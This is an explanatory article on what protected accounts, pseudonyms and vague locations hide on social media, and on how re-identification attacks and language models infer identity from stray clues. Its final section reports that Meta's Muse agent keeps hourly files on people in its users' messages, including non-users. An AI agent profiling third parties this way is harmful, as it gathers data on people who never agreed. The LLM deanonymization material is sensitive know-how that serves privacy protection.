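# Protected accounts, pseudonyms and vague locations on social media: what they hide and what AI models can still infer

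## Who a profile is hidden from, and what counts as being identified

Social media users who do not want a public profile in their own name usually rely on one or more of three protections. They can make the account protected (some platforms call this private or locked), so that only approved followers can read the posts. They can post under a pseudonym, a lasting name other than their legal one, under which they build up a history of posts. They can also state their location vaguely, giving a region instead of a town. How much these protections hide depends on who is looking, what that person already knows, and how much effort or money the search takes.

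Joanne Tisdale, an invented user, is a night nurse at the only hospital in a town of 20,000. Her public profile shows her full name, her photograph and her employer. She posts about short staffing, a bad back, the river path where she runs after work and her sister's wedding. Her manager, or a patient who remembers the name on her badge, can find all of it with one search. A former partner can work out from her remarks about shifts which nights her house is empty. She would tell most of these things to anyone in the hospital canteen, but on her profile they are all in one place, under a name that anyone can look up.

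In *The Case for Online Obscurity*, the legal scholars Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) call information obscure online when it lacks at least one of four things an outsider needs to find or understand it: visibility to search engines, open access, identification of the person, and clarity. A protected account removes open access and, with it, most search visibility. A pseudonym removes identification, and a vague location removes some clarity. Hartzog and Stutzman treat obscurity as a matter of degree. They consider an invitation-only blog that search engines cannot index close to completely obscure, and a Twitter account with a first name and a blurry photograph only slightly obscure. Obscurity also depends on the observer. Overheard gossip, for example, means little to a listener who does not know the person discussed.

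### The observers

Six kinds of observer matter for an account like Joanne's.

| Observer | What the observer already has | What the observer can spend |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger searching a name | The name, perhaps a face or a workplace | A few minutes, a few dollars |
| Employer or acquaintance | Her job, town, colleagues and way of talking | An evening, or a word with one of her followers |
| Stalker who knows her | Years of private detail | Months of effort |
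| Bulk data collector | Records on millions of people, little interest in her | Large sums in total, almost nothing per person |
| The platform | Her posts, followers, sign-up details and connection logs | Hardly anything, since the data is already in its systems |
| State with legal powers | Official records | Investigators' time, and orders that compel others to hand over data |

A stranger can look up some public records for a few dollars. Anyone can run a criminal-history search on the Michigan state police's website for $10, according to the State Bar of Michigan. Search Systems, a commercial directory of records offices, lists US federal court files at 10 cents a page. But the Michigan search requires a name, so a stranger who has only a pseudonym can't use it.

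Employers and acquaintances can get round a restriction through someone who already has access. Hartzog and Stutzman describe a New Jersey case, *Pietrylo v. Hillstone Restaurant Group*, in which a restaurant worker set up an invitation-only group on the social network MySpace so that staff could complain about their employer. One member gave the managers her password, which let them in without any technical fault. The court found that the group could expect only invited users to read the discussion.

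At the other extreme, the bulk collector has no reason to care about Joanne. LexisNexis' sales brochure *Differences that Deliver Public Records on Lexis Advance Snapshot* advertises more than 78 billion public records and describes a litigator who used them to find a Colorado defendant's classic cars, which were registered in Florida under an old girlfriend's name. A bulk collector will take whatever it can match automatically and leave the rest, because spending an hour of human attention on each person would make the business unprofitable.

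None of the three protections was designed to hide anything from the platform. The platform stores protected posts just as it stores public ones, and it usually has an email address or telephone number for a pseudonymous user. A government may be able to obtain this information. Hartzog and Selinger (2015), in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, describe the "third-party doctrine" of US law as it then stood, under which people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they had disclosed to someone else. Account settings therefore do little for someone who is worried about a government rather than a manager.

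### Traits, links and names

Observers also want different things, and an account can hold against one aim while it fails against another.

Suppose Joanne moves to a pseudonym. Attribute inference means working out a trait from text that does not state it, such as concluding from her posts that she is in her forties and has a back injury. An advertiser can use those traits without learning who she is. Linking means establishing that two accounts belong to the same person, or that an account belongs to a named person. If someone links her nursing account to her old account on a running forum, the forum posts may contain the town that the nursing posts leave out. Deanonymization is the type of linking that connects a pseudonymous account to a real identity, which would let her manager see that the complaints about staffing are hers.

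Attackers also differ in what they start with. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes someone who has an account and wants to identify its owner, as in doxxing (exposing a person's identity online against their will), from a stalker who knows the person and wants to find their hidden account. Another attacker has several pseudonymous accounts and wants to know which ones share an owner. The stalker's task can be easier than the doxxer's, because someone who already knows Joanne's habits can check each suspicious account against them, whereas a stranger who starts from the account must first think of her as a possible owner.

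### Clues and the crowd they leave

Removing a name hides less than most people expect. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) distinguishes explicit identifiers from quasi-identifiers. An explicit identifier is data that lets a stranger contact someone directly, such as a name with an address or a telephone number. A quasi-identifier is a combination of ordinary details that only one person, or very few people, share. On social media, people mention such details in passing, one at a time. Each is an implicit clue, which names nobody but narrows down who or where the author is.

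Each clue reduces the number of people who could have written a set of posts. Say that Joanne's pseudonymous account gives only a region of three million people. Her posts show that she is a nurse, which leaves perhaps 30,000. She works at the only hospital in a small riverside town, which leaves 400, and she works nights, which leaves 60. Only one of those 60 had a sister who married in June. The people who fit everything known about an author form the anonymity set, and the smaller it is, the closer the author is to being identified. The privacy researcher Marit Hansen similarly wrote in a draft glossary for internet engineers that anonymity requires a set of people with potentially the same attributes. A colleague on the ward starts from the 60, so the wedding alone is enough to identify Joanne.

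A few basic details can leave very few candidates. Sweeney found that only two black women lived in the Illinois town of Hampshire in the 1990 census, so race, sex and postal code nearly identified them even without a date of birth. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, object to simply counting candidates, since some may be far likelier than others. If there are ten possible authors but one has a 90% chance of being the right one, the other nine provide little protection.

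Two numbers, precision and recall, measure how well an attack on many accounts works. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly identifies. An attacker who faces 100 findable people, names 20 and gets 18 right has a precision of 90% and a recall of 18%. Sweeney tried to identify volunteers who had put their DNA data online without their names. About 579 of them had given a zip code (the US postal code), a birth date and a sex, and she put names to 241, as Schneier (2013) reported in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*. The project that held the data confirmed 97% of those names, if nicknames count, which gives a precision of 97% and a recall of about 40%. The Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?*, from Sweeney's group, gives the precision as a range, 84 to 97%.

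An attacker can usually raise precision, but lower recall, by guessing only when the evidence is strong. Both numbers also depend on the candidate pool, the set of accounts or people among which the attacker looks for a match. A coin toss between two candidates is right half the time, as Lermen and colleagues point out, but picking the right one from 10,000 requires real evidence. If the author is not in the pool, every guess wrongly identifies a bystander.

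### Two attacks on data without names

Sweeney's 2000 paper began with hospital records that many American states collected and shared. The records contained each patient's zip code, birth date and sex but no name or address. For $20 she bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had the same three items alongside each voter's name. Anyone with both datasets could match the records on those items and find a named person's diagnosis. Her earliest example, according to the Data Privacy Lab, was William Weld, a former governor of the state.

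This works because Cambridge had far more possible combinations of zip code, sex and birth date than voters. Five zip codes, two sexes and 365 birthdays in each of 100 years make 365,000 combinations, and the list held only 54,805 voters. If every combination had been equally likely, about 86% of the voters would have shared theirs with nobody. For the country as a whole, Sweeney estimated from 1990 census counts that the three items probably singled out 87% of the population, or 216 million of 248 million people. The share fell to 53% with town in place of zip code, and to 18% with county. Golle repeated the zip code estimate with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%. Sweeney's 87% may therefore be too high, but by either estimate the combination identifies most Americans.

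Narayanan and Shmatikov then showed that an attacker does not need demographic data. In October 2006 Netflix, at the time a DVD rental service, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. The researchers asked how much an outsider would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record.

Their algorithm scores every record by how well it agrees with the ratings and dates the outsider knows. Films rated by fewer subscribers count for more. Each film's weight is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 raters weighs two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The algorithm declares a match only if the best record beats the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores, and otherwise abstains. Eight ratings were enough to single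 out 99% of records, even with two ratings wrong and the dates off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. For the remaining 32%, those two ratings still narrowed the candidates from 480,189 records to the equivalent of about eight. The researchers remarked that a water-cooler chat with a colleague might provide enough information for such a search.

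They also tried the method on a few dozen real users of IMDb, a website where people rate films publicly, often under their own names. For two of them, the best-matching Netflix records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next candidate, while for nearly everyone else the gap was no more than 2. Nobody could confirm the matches, and Narayanan and Shmatikov offered them as a proof of concept. The Netflix record matched to one of the two users revealed political and probably religious views that his public ratings had not. The researchers also warned that once a person's film history is linked to their real name, any new pseudonym under which they mention the same films can be traced back to them.

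Both attacks used tables, in which a zip code or a rating sits in a known column and a computer can compare it with the same column in another table. Joanne's posts are ordinary text, so somebody had to read them, notice that "the only hospital" and "the river path" were clues, and search for the town. Lermen and colleagues argue that pseudonymous accounts went largely unharmed for years after the Netflix result because an attacker needed either structured data or skilled investigators, who were reserved for high-value targets.

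### Practical obscurity

American law uses the term "practical obscurity" for the protection that public facts have while gathering them takes too much effort. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), a CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for the rap sheet, or compiled criminal record, of Charles Medico, whose family company a state commission had tied to organized crime. The U.S. Supreme Court refused the request and recognized a privacy interest in the rap sheet's practical obscurity, even though any arrest or conviction on it might already have been on public file in a courthouse. In a passage that Hartzog and Stutzman quote, the Court saw "a vast difference" between records that turn up after a diligent search of courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place.

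Hartzog and Selinger argue that obscurity protects information because only people who think it worth the effort will look for something that is hard to find or interpret. This makes discovery less likely, but it doesn't stop someone who is determined. Some lawyers reject obscurity as a ground for privacy. Jane Kirtley, whom Hartzog and Stutzman cite, argued in 1995 that moving a public record from paper to a computer should not alter its public nature. Others accepted the idea but thought it was out of date, and wrote in law review articles in 2002, 2008 and 2010 that the internet and its search engines had ended practical obscurity.

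Those claims that practical obscurity was dead were premature, at least for pseudonymous accounts. Search engines made it easy to find a page that contained a given name or phrase, but someone still had to read four years of a stranger's posts to work out which hospital she meant. Language models, AI systems that process and produce text, can do that reading, and Lermen and colleagues conclude from their matching experiments that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. In their account, the models mostly pick up the same signals a skilled investigator would, at a much lower cost. A determined stalker gains least from the change because he was always willing to put in the hours. A manager with one free evening gains more, and a bulk collector, who could never afford to pay someone to read Joanne's posts, gains most.

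## Protecting the account: what the setting hides and what stays visible

Protecting the account is the only one of the three protections that hides posts from outsiders. If Joanne uses a pseudonym or names only her region, anyone can still read four years of remarks about night shifts and the river path, and so can a language model. If she protects the account, a manager or bulk collector who isn't an approved follower has no posts to give a model, however good the model is. Outsiders can still use her profile page, her comments on other people's posts, old copies of her own posts, her friends' public accounts and whatever her followers pass on.

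### What strangers still see

On X, formerly Twitter, posts are public by default, even to people without an account. Once a user protects them with a single setting, new followers need approval and only followers can read or search the posts, according to X's *About public and protected Posts*. The setting doesn't hide the biography, location, website or picture, which X's *About profile visibility settings* describes as always public. But users can choose who sees their birth date, and dates entered since January 2022 are visible only to the user by default. If Joanne's biography mentions night nursing and her picture shows her in the hospital's uniform, a stranger can learn her job and employer without reading her posts.

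A private Instagram account works in much the same way. Only approved followers can see the user's photos, videos and lists of followers and followed accounts, according to Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts*. Anyone can still see the profile picture and biography, according to the British charity Childnet. *How to make Instagram private*, a guide from the privacy company Incogni, adds the username and the numbers of posts and followers. It also says strangers can see which public accounts a private user follows. This and Meta's description can both be true, because Meta is describing the lists on the user's own profile, while a stranger may find her name in a public account's follower list.

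On Instagram and Facebook, a comment on someone else's public post is public too, whatever the commenter's own setting. PPC Land's *Meta to use public posts to train AI models* quotes Meta documentation that lists comments on public Instagram accounts as "always public". If Joanne writes under the local newspaper's post that her ward was two nurses short last night, everyone can read it. On X, by contrast, only followers can see a protected user's reply, so the person she is answering won't see it unless they follow her.

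Facebook users choose an audience for each post, such as Public or Friends. In some countries they can also lock the whole profile. iGeeksBlog's *How to lock your Facebook profile* reports that locking restricts old and new posts to friends, and that strangers see only the name, small versions of the profile and cover photos, the gender and the hometown. If a user otherwise gives only a region, the hometown is a strong clue to their location, so it is worth removing.

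Threads, Meta's text-based network, has a privacy setting separate from Instagram's, so someone with a private Instagram account can have a public Threads profile under the same handle.

The table shows what a stranger can see when the user has chosen the strictest setting. Rows marked with a year describe the rules of that year.

| Platform | Posts | Replies and comments | Follower or friend list | Name, photo, biography, handle | Default for adults | Default for teenagers |
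|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Public | Protected under 18 |
| Instagram | Hidden | Visible on public accounts | Hidden | Visible | Public | Private |
| Facebook, audience set to Friends | Hidden | Visible on public posts | Has its own setting | Name, photo and handle visible; other details vary | Friends, for posts | Friends, for posts and friends list |
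| Threads (2025) | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Public | Private under 16, in some countries under 18 |
| Mastodon, followers-only posts (2025) | Hidden | Hidden if also followers-only | Has its own setting | Visible | Public | Same as for adults |
| Bluesky (2025) | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Public | Public |
| Reddit, profile history hidden (2025) | Visible in public communities | Visible in public communities | Hidden | Visible, though a real name is optional | Public | Public |

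Teenagers get more private default settings than adults on several platforms. Instagram makes accounts private by default for everyone under 16 and for new users under 18, and under-16s need a parent's permission to change this, according to Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024). Since June 2025, these rules have applied in every country where Instagram operates. On Facebook, the default audience for the posts, stories and friends lists of users aged 13 to 17 is their friends, according to Meta's *Facebook and Messenger Teen Accounts* (2025).

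These defaults depend on the platform knowing the user's age. On X, users who enter a birth date that makes them under 18 start with protected posts, but Hwb's *X (formerly 'Twitter')*, a guide on the Welsh government's education site, warns that nobody verifies the date. Meta required teenagers who tried to use an account with an adult birthday to prove their age, then announced in March 2025 that it was dropping the requirement. It had worked less well than hoped and had locked out some parents who shared a device with their children. The company turned instead to technology that looks for accounts likely to belong to teenagers.

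Most people seem to keep the default setting. When Instagram tested a private default, eight in ten young people accepted it at sign-up, according to Meta's *Giving Young People a Safer, More Private Experience on Instagram* (2021). Joanne is an adult, so her account is public unless she changes the setting. If she has a business profile, she must first convert it to a personal one, because Instagram does not let business profiles go private.

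### Networks without a true protected account

Bluesky had no protected accounts in 2025, and its open protocol lets other companies read and copy posts. Users could ask apps not to show their account to logged-out visitors. Bluesky's own app complied, but other apps could ignore the request. On Bluesky, Joanne would therefore have to rely on using a pseudonym and leaving identifying details out of her posts.

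Reddit also lacks an account-level setting that restricts posts to approved followers. In June 2025 it began letting users hide their posts and comments from their profile page. This makes it harder to read everything one person has written, but anyone who reads the community where they posted can still see those posts. In private communities, only people the moderators have approved can read posts.

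Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, comes closer, but it takes two settings. Users can require approval for new followers, and they can restrict each post to followers. If someone turns on approval but keeps posting publicly, strangers can still read those posts on her profile. Mastodon also sends followers-only posts to the servers her followers use, so the administrators of those servers can access them.

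### Posts from before the switch

On X, protecting an account also hides its old posts from public view and from public search on the site. However, X says that people who already had a post in their home timeline may still see it, although they can't open its details or interact with it. On Facebook, a new default audience applies only to future posts, and a separate tool restricts older public posts to friends. Mastodon posts keep the visibility they had when the user published them.

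Existing followers also keep their access when an account becomes protected. X and Childnet both advise users to block any followers they no longer want to see their posts. If Joanne protects a five-year-old account without checking her follower list, a former partner, former colleagues and people she doesn't remember may still be able to see what she posts.

Unprotecting an X account makes all its previously protected posts public, according to X's *How to protect and unprotect your Posts*. Someone who has used a protected account to write freely for 30 friends, then unprotects it for a week to promote a charity run, also makes all those earlier posts public. Using a separate public account for the promotion would avoid this.

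No setting can remove copies of posts that are already stored outside the platform. X can't remove material from other websites, and it directs users to Google's removal procedure. Google stopped linking to its cached copies of pages in 2024, but a search result can still show a few lines of an old post until Google visits the page again. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine may hold a full copy, which the account's owner has to ask the Archive separately to remove. Programs that copy pages in bulk, called scrapers, may also have saved the posts in datasets that the user will never hear of.

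Protecting an account makes further data collection harder, but a company that already downloaded the posts still has them. X does not share protected accounts' data through its API, the interface other companies' software uses to request data. The marketing firm Audiense therefore can't analyze such an account's followers, as it explains in *Why can't I run an insights followers' report for an X account*.

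AI training raises the same problem. Meta's global privacy director told Australian legislators that the company had trained its models partly on public Facebook posts going back to 2007, according to GZERO Media's *Your Facebook and Instagram posts are now AI training data*. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reports that Meta has promised not to use deleted public posts for future training. That promise concerns deletion and doesn't change models already trained on a post. People who want the strongest protection for old posts should therefore delete those they no longer need as well as protect the account.

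### What the platform may still do with protected posts

The platform can use protected posts commercially. Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect on 16 December 2025, includes "content you create, like posts, comments or audio" in the information Meta may use to personalize advertisements, and does not limit this to public content. Joanne's private posts about her back could therefore influence which advertisements she sees. Meta says it gives special protection to some sensitive information and does not use it for advertisements, but this applies to information that users choose to provide as sensitive information. The policy also allows people to review the information manually.

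For AI development, the same policy lists a narrower range of data: public content, people's interactions with Meta's AI features, and information from partners and other third parties. Meta had similarly stated in *Privacy Matters* (2023) that it had not trained its generative models on private posts. X told users in 2024 that it did not train its chatbot, Grok, on posts from private accounts.

Followers can still share a protected post with Meta's AI. Meta's list of AI interactions covers what "you or others" exchange with its AI. If a follower pastes Joanne's post into Meta's chatbot and asks for a witty reply, the post becomes part of an interaction that Meta may use for AI development without her agreement.

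Companies also set these rules and can change them at short notice. In July 2026 Meta launched an image generator that could use content from public Instagram profiles, and it automatically opted in every user with a public profile, according to Scripps News' *Meta AI image tool can use public Instagram posts* (2026). Meta withdrew the feature within days, as Kaspersky's *Meta briefly let its AI train on Instagram posts… before backpedaling* reports. Users whose accounts were already private did not need to know about the opt-out. Business accounts cannot be made private, and Meta is widening its rights over their content, including material from linked websites, as the Ukrainian outlet Texty reported in *Персональні дані для штучного інтелекту Meta* (2026).

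Meta also discloses information in response to search warrants, court orders and subpoenas, and it says civil litigants as well as police send such requests. In a lawsuit, a court may also order a user to hand over her own posts. A protected complaint by Joanne about her hospital could therefore still end up in an employment case.

### Leaks through approved followers

Every approved follower can copy what they see, and no platform can prevent someone from photographing a screen. X warns that followers may capture and share posts. A screenshot usually includes the author's name, picture and handle, and current AI models can read text in images, so they can make inferences from a protected post if someone shares a screenshot of it.

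The web address of a picture or video in a protected X post is not itself protected, so anyone who receives the address can open the file. Instagram warned in an older help page, *Privacy Settings & Information*, that if a user also shared a private post to another social network, anyone with the link could view it.

Users can also grant access by mistake. A stranger can copy a colleague's name and photograph, invent a story about a lost password and send a follow request. Joanne is likely to approve it if she recognizes the face, so the safest response is to ask the colleague in person or by telephone. A thief who takes over a real follower's account can read everything that follower can read without sending a request, as the managers in the *Pietrylo* case could once they had a member's password. A third-party app that Joanne has connected to her X account may also be able to see her protected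 posts.

Reposting used to be a common cause of accidental leaks. In Twitter's early years, people repeated a message by copying its text into their own post after "RT" and the author's handle. When a follower with a public account did this to a protected tweet, both the text and the author's handle became public. *RT @IWantPrivacy* (2010), by Brendan Meeder and colleagues, found more than four million tweets that exposed protected content this way.

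X has since blocked the simplest form of this leak. Followers can't use the repost button on a protected post, with or without a comment. The button has also largely replaced copying by hand, so people are less likely to expose a friend's post out of habit. The 2010 count is therefore a poor guide to how often protected posts leak today, but it shows that many leaks can come from followers who mean no harm. A follower can still screenshot a joke to show to friends without thinking about the setting.

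The chance of a leak rises with the number of followers. Suppose each follower has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of 30 followers leaks anything is 0.99^30, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one leak. That chance reaches 50% with 69 followers and 95% with 300.

The 1% is an invented figure, and real followers don't act independently. Joanne's colleagues hear the same rumours and may turn against her over the same quarrel. If either all her followers leaked or none did, the chance of a leak would stay at 1% however many she had. Followers also differ in how likely they are to leak. If 29 friends would never leak anything and one acquaintance has a 30% chance of doing so, the average is still 1%, but the chance of a leak is 30%, and removing that acquaintance reduces it to zero. It therefore makes sense for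 Joanne to consider the few followers she trusts least before the total number.

Leaks also differ in size. A screenshot usually exposes one post, which may contain one or two clues. A fake follower or a stolen account exposes the entire history, and an intruder can give all of it to a language model at once. If an account has years of posts, approving one fake follower can do more damage than several friends sharing screenshots.

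### Checking the account from outside

The setting itself is the first thing to check. On X it is under "Privacy and safety", in the section on audience and tagging, where the box for protecting posts should be ticked, according to SWGfL's *X checklist*, from a British online safety charity. Users should then look at the account as a stranger would:

1. Open a private browsing window, which starts without the user's logins, and enter the address of the profile. A protected X profile shows a notice that only approved users can see the posts, as described in TweetEraser's *How To Protect Tweets*.
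2. Read the name, picture, biography, location and website as if they belonged to someone else, and note what they reveal together.
3. Open the saved address of an old post, and then the address of a picture from a protected post. The post should be closed, but the picture may open.
4. Search for the handle in quotation marks on at least two search engines, and enter the profile's address in the Wayback Machine.

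This check can be falsely reassuring. X and Instagram often ask logged-out visitors to sign in before showing them much, so an empty page may be due to the sign-in wall rather than the privacy setting. A more reliable test is to ask a friend who does not follow the account to look at it while logged in, and to look under public posts the user has commented on.

Posts from an account that has always been protected should not appear in search engines. If they do, X advises the user to change their password immediately and revoke access for any third-party apps they don't trust. The user can also report when and where the posts appeared.

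### Reasons for and against protecting an account

The case for protection is strongest for people who mainly write to friends. Joanne loses nothing if strangers can't read her remarks about her back and her sister's wedding. On X, protecting an account also hides its posts from accounts the user has blocked. Blocking alone no longer does this, according to ABC News' *You may have blocked someone on X*. With her account protected, Joanne's former partner would need an approved account, or a friend who has one, to work out from her posts when her house is empty.

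The main drawback of protecting an account is that it reaches fewer people. New readers can't find protected posts through search or reposts, and they have to request access before they know whether the account interests them. A freelancer who finds clients through her posts, or a campaigner who needs thousands of people to see a petition, would lose most of the benefit of being on the platform. Protection also makes it hard to take part in public debate. On X, only a protected user's followers can see her replies, so if she corrects a politician's claim about nurses' pay, he won't see the correction unless he follows her.

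Protecting all her posts would keep Joanne safer, but it would also hide her complaints about short staffing from journalists and hospital inspectors, who might act on them. The thirty friends who could still see the posts may sympathize, but they can't add nurses to the ward. She can instead use a protected account for family, health and daily routine and a separate public one for working conditions. The public account would need a pseudonym if she doesn't want her manager to know it is hers.

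## What followers, friends and relatives reveal about a protected user

Suppose Joanne protects her account and replaces the picture of herself in uniform. Strangers can no longer read her posts, but her sister's public wedding album still shows her, and a colleague with a public account still writes "see you on the ward tonight" to her handle. Both have her telephone number and may have shared it with an app through their address books. An observer can also guess Joanne's age, job or politics from those of friends who never mention her, because people tend to befriend others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily.

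### Guessing traits from friends' profiles

In 2009, Elena Zheleva and Lise Getoor studied how an attacker could infer the traits of private users on social networks that mixed public and private profiles. The attacker could not open a private profile but could see the user's friends and groups, which networks often left visible. A program learned from the public profiles which friendships and groups went with a trait, then guessed the trait for private users. Much of the useful information came from the groups. In 2010, Alan Mislove and colleagues showed that knowing the traits of as few as 20% of users was enough to infer certain traits of the others with high accuracy. In *All liaisons are dangerous when all your friends are known to us* (2010), Gayo-Avello concluded from experiments on sensitive traits that merely publishing one's contacts puts privacy at risk.

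Guesses about a user based on their friends vary a lot in accuracy. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) used an archived copy of Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook, in which about a million users had stated which sex they were interested in. The researchers hid this for a random share of them and trained a program to guess it from the profiles of people up to three friendships away. Gay women made up about 2% of users, and up to 60% of the users the program labelled as gay women were labelled correctly, which is far better than chance. However, the program found only 2 to 4% of the gay women whose orientation had been hidden.

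Protecting an account limits who can use this method. The platform always has a record of who follows whom, but an outsider who can't see Joanne's follower list has to work out who she is connected to from public activity, such as which accounts write to her.

### Messages addressed to the user

Those messages can reveal traits by themselves. Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017), in *Writer Profiling Without the Writer’s Text*, collected Twitter users who had publicly stated a trait, such as their religion or diet, and had received at least 100 tweets. For each trait, they trained a program on the words, topics, emoji and style of the tweets sent to these users, without using anything the users had written. Some clues were obvious, such as calling the recipient "bro". They compared the results with always guessing the most common answer, with predictions from the user's own tweets, and with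 predictions from whatever the user's contacts tweeted to anyone.

The table shows the percentage of people each method classified correctly.

| Trait | Most common answer | User's own tweets | Contacts' tweets to anyone | Tweets addressed to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 52.0 | 75.2 | 71.7 | 79.8 |
| Religion | 63.2 | 71.5 | 78.9 | 74.4 |
| Diet | 51.3 | 55.7 | 54.2 | 62.6 |
| Extroversion | 64.8 | 65.3 | 64.2 | 67.3 |

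Incoming tweets predicted all four traits better than the user's own tweets did, but gender was the only one on which they beat the most common answer by a wide margin. For extroversion, they scored 67.3%, while calling everybody an introvert would have scored 64.8%. For age, the user's own tweets worked best, with a typical error of about 4 years, against 5.4 years for incoming tweets and 6.2 for always guessing the average.

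Most of the improvement in the program's predictions came from the first handful of senders, and adding more than 20 helped little. Closer friends revealed more about gender and age than distant ones did, but not about religion, diet or extroversion. Jurgens and colleagues suggest that friends adapt their language less to traits they can't easily see.

A protected user with 30 friends may receive far fewer than 100 public messages, so these figures probably overstate what a stranger could learn about her from such messages. But the method is old, and it relied on 2,625 predefined features and separate training for each trait. A current language model can read the same messages without special training and can understand a plain statement such as "good luck on nights this week".

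### How much friends' posts predict

Researchers have also studied whether friends' posts can replace the user's own. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) collected about 30.9 million public posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each of them mentioned most often. They estimated how often an ideal program could correctly guess a user's next word. Using the user's own past posts, it would be right about 53% of the time on average, which is high for a vocabulary of some 5,000 words. Using the posts of eight or nine contacts alone, it would be about as accurate.

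The researchers then extrapolated to a larger number of contacts. They estimated that the contacts' posts alone would allow at most 60.8% accuracy, and that adding the user's own posts would raise this limit to 64.0%. Since 60.8 is 95% of 64.0, they concluded that a platform could keep about 95% of its potential predictive accuracy after a user left, as long as the user's friends stayed.

That 95% is a ratio between two upper limits on prediction accuracy. It does not measure the accuracy of a profile, and no program made any predictions. When the researchers repeated the calculation with posts by people who had no connection to the user, the limit was still 51.2%, because people who write in English use many of the same phrases and discuss the same news. Using posts by the user's real friends therefore raised the limit by only about 10 percentage points.

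Friends' posts were much less useful when researchers tested the idea with language models. In *Limits to Predicting Online Speech Using Large Language Models*, Remeli, Hardt and Williamson (2024) gave three models 6.25 million posts by more than 5,000 X users and their contacts, and measured how uncertain the models were about each user's next words. Friends' posts gave poor predictions, and the user's own posts were consistently more useful. Even with the best context, users' posts were about as hard to predict as financial news without any context. A revised version of the paper covers four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and reaches the same conclusion.

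The later result should count for more with someone worried about language models, because it measures what real models did. It is good news for protected users, since hiding their own posts removes the most informative text. But a friend's post can reveal facts about a user even if it barely helps a model predict the user's words. For example, "happy 40th!" reveals Joanne's exact age but does little to help a model guess her next sentence.

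None of these studies was designed to find anyone's legal name. The researchers started with accounts they already had and guessed traits or words. If a program correctly infers that Joanne is a woman of about 40 who doesn't eat meat, thousands of people in her region still fit. Friends are more dangerous when they state the missing fact outright, for example by tagging her under her full name in a photograph taken outside the hospital.

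### Contact syncing and shadow profiles

Many apps offer contact syncing, which uses the phone's address book to suggest people the user knows. It gives the company the names, phone numbers and email addresses of people who never agreed to it, including some who have no account. A file that a company builds about a person from what others have provided is called a shadow profile. The issue arose in 2011, when an advocacy group based in Ireland made accusations against Facebook, according to Scientific American's *Social Media Sites Can Profile Your Contacts*.

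In 2013 a bug revealed that Facebook had taken email addresses and telephone numbers from some users' contact lists and attached them to other people's accounts, according to Sarigol and colleagues. Facebook fixed the bug, but its officials said that collecting the data did not breach privacy because users had submitted it voluntarily.

Address books also reveal relationships. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) combined members' friendships within a network with their email contacts outside it. From these they could deduce a substantial proportion of the relationships between people who had never joined.

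David Garcia, who co-wrote the Friendster study, later tested whether a network could have predicted people's traits before they joined. In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (2017), he went back through Friendster's growth and used data from the members at each stage to predict the sexual orientation and relationship status of people who had not yet joined. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contact lists, and each effect strengthened the other.

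Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, used Twitter users' contacts to guess where the users lived. For each user in a random sample, they looked only at contacts who had joined Twitter before that user and had used its mobile app, and they guessed the most common city among those contacts. Half of the guesses were within 68.7 km of the right place, and 32% were the right city. When they used randomly chosen users instead of contacts, the median error was 6,308.9 km.

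That baseline is easy to beat, since a random Twitter user may live on another continent. The study also assumed that everyone who posted from the app had shared their contacts. Still, if someone gives only a region, an estimate with an error of 68.7 km would often confirm that region, and in about a third of cases the friends would also reveal the city.

These studies show that a platform could build shadow profiles, but they don't show that any platform does. Garcia made the same point in Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*. He used only basic public information, so a company with private messages and complete contact lists could presumably do better.

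### Meta's Muse agent and its notes on other people

In autumn 2026 journalists reported that Muse, Meta's AI personal assistant, was keeping notes on its users' contacts. Muse, which Meta had launched in September, is an AI agent, a language model that takes a series of steps by itself to finish a task. It can read a user's email and carry out tasks such as shopping.

TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined the agent's internal instructions, which users can open in its file browser. According to TIME, every hour Muse updates its files on the user and on people mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read, including people who don't use Muse. The files record how the user met these people, what interests they share, what they have quarrelled about, and the "tensions and alliances" in the group.

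Wired had reported much the same a few days earlier, based on instructions that the AI safety researcher Karan Joshi had extracted. *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one instruction that called for a "page for every person in the user's life". *Meta’s Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026) points out that Muse requires more personal data than any of Meta's earlier apps because it gives advice on health, finances and relationships.

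Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. A spokesperson said that Muse remembers what matters to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share", to be helpful. Meta also says it does not share the data with its advertising system or with other users' agents. The agents do pass on general lessons, such as when reminders work best, after removing names and other identifying details. When TIME published its report in October, Meta was still planning the encryption that would prevent the company from reading the files.

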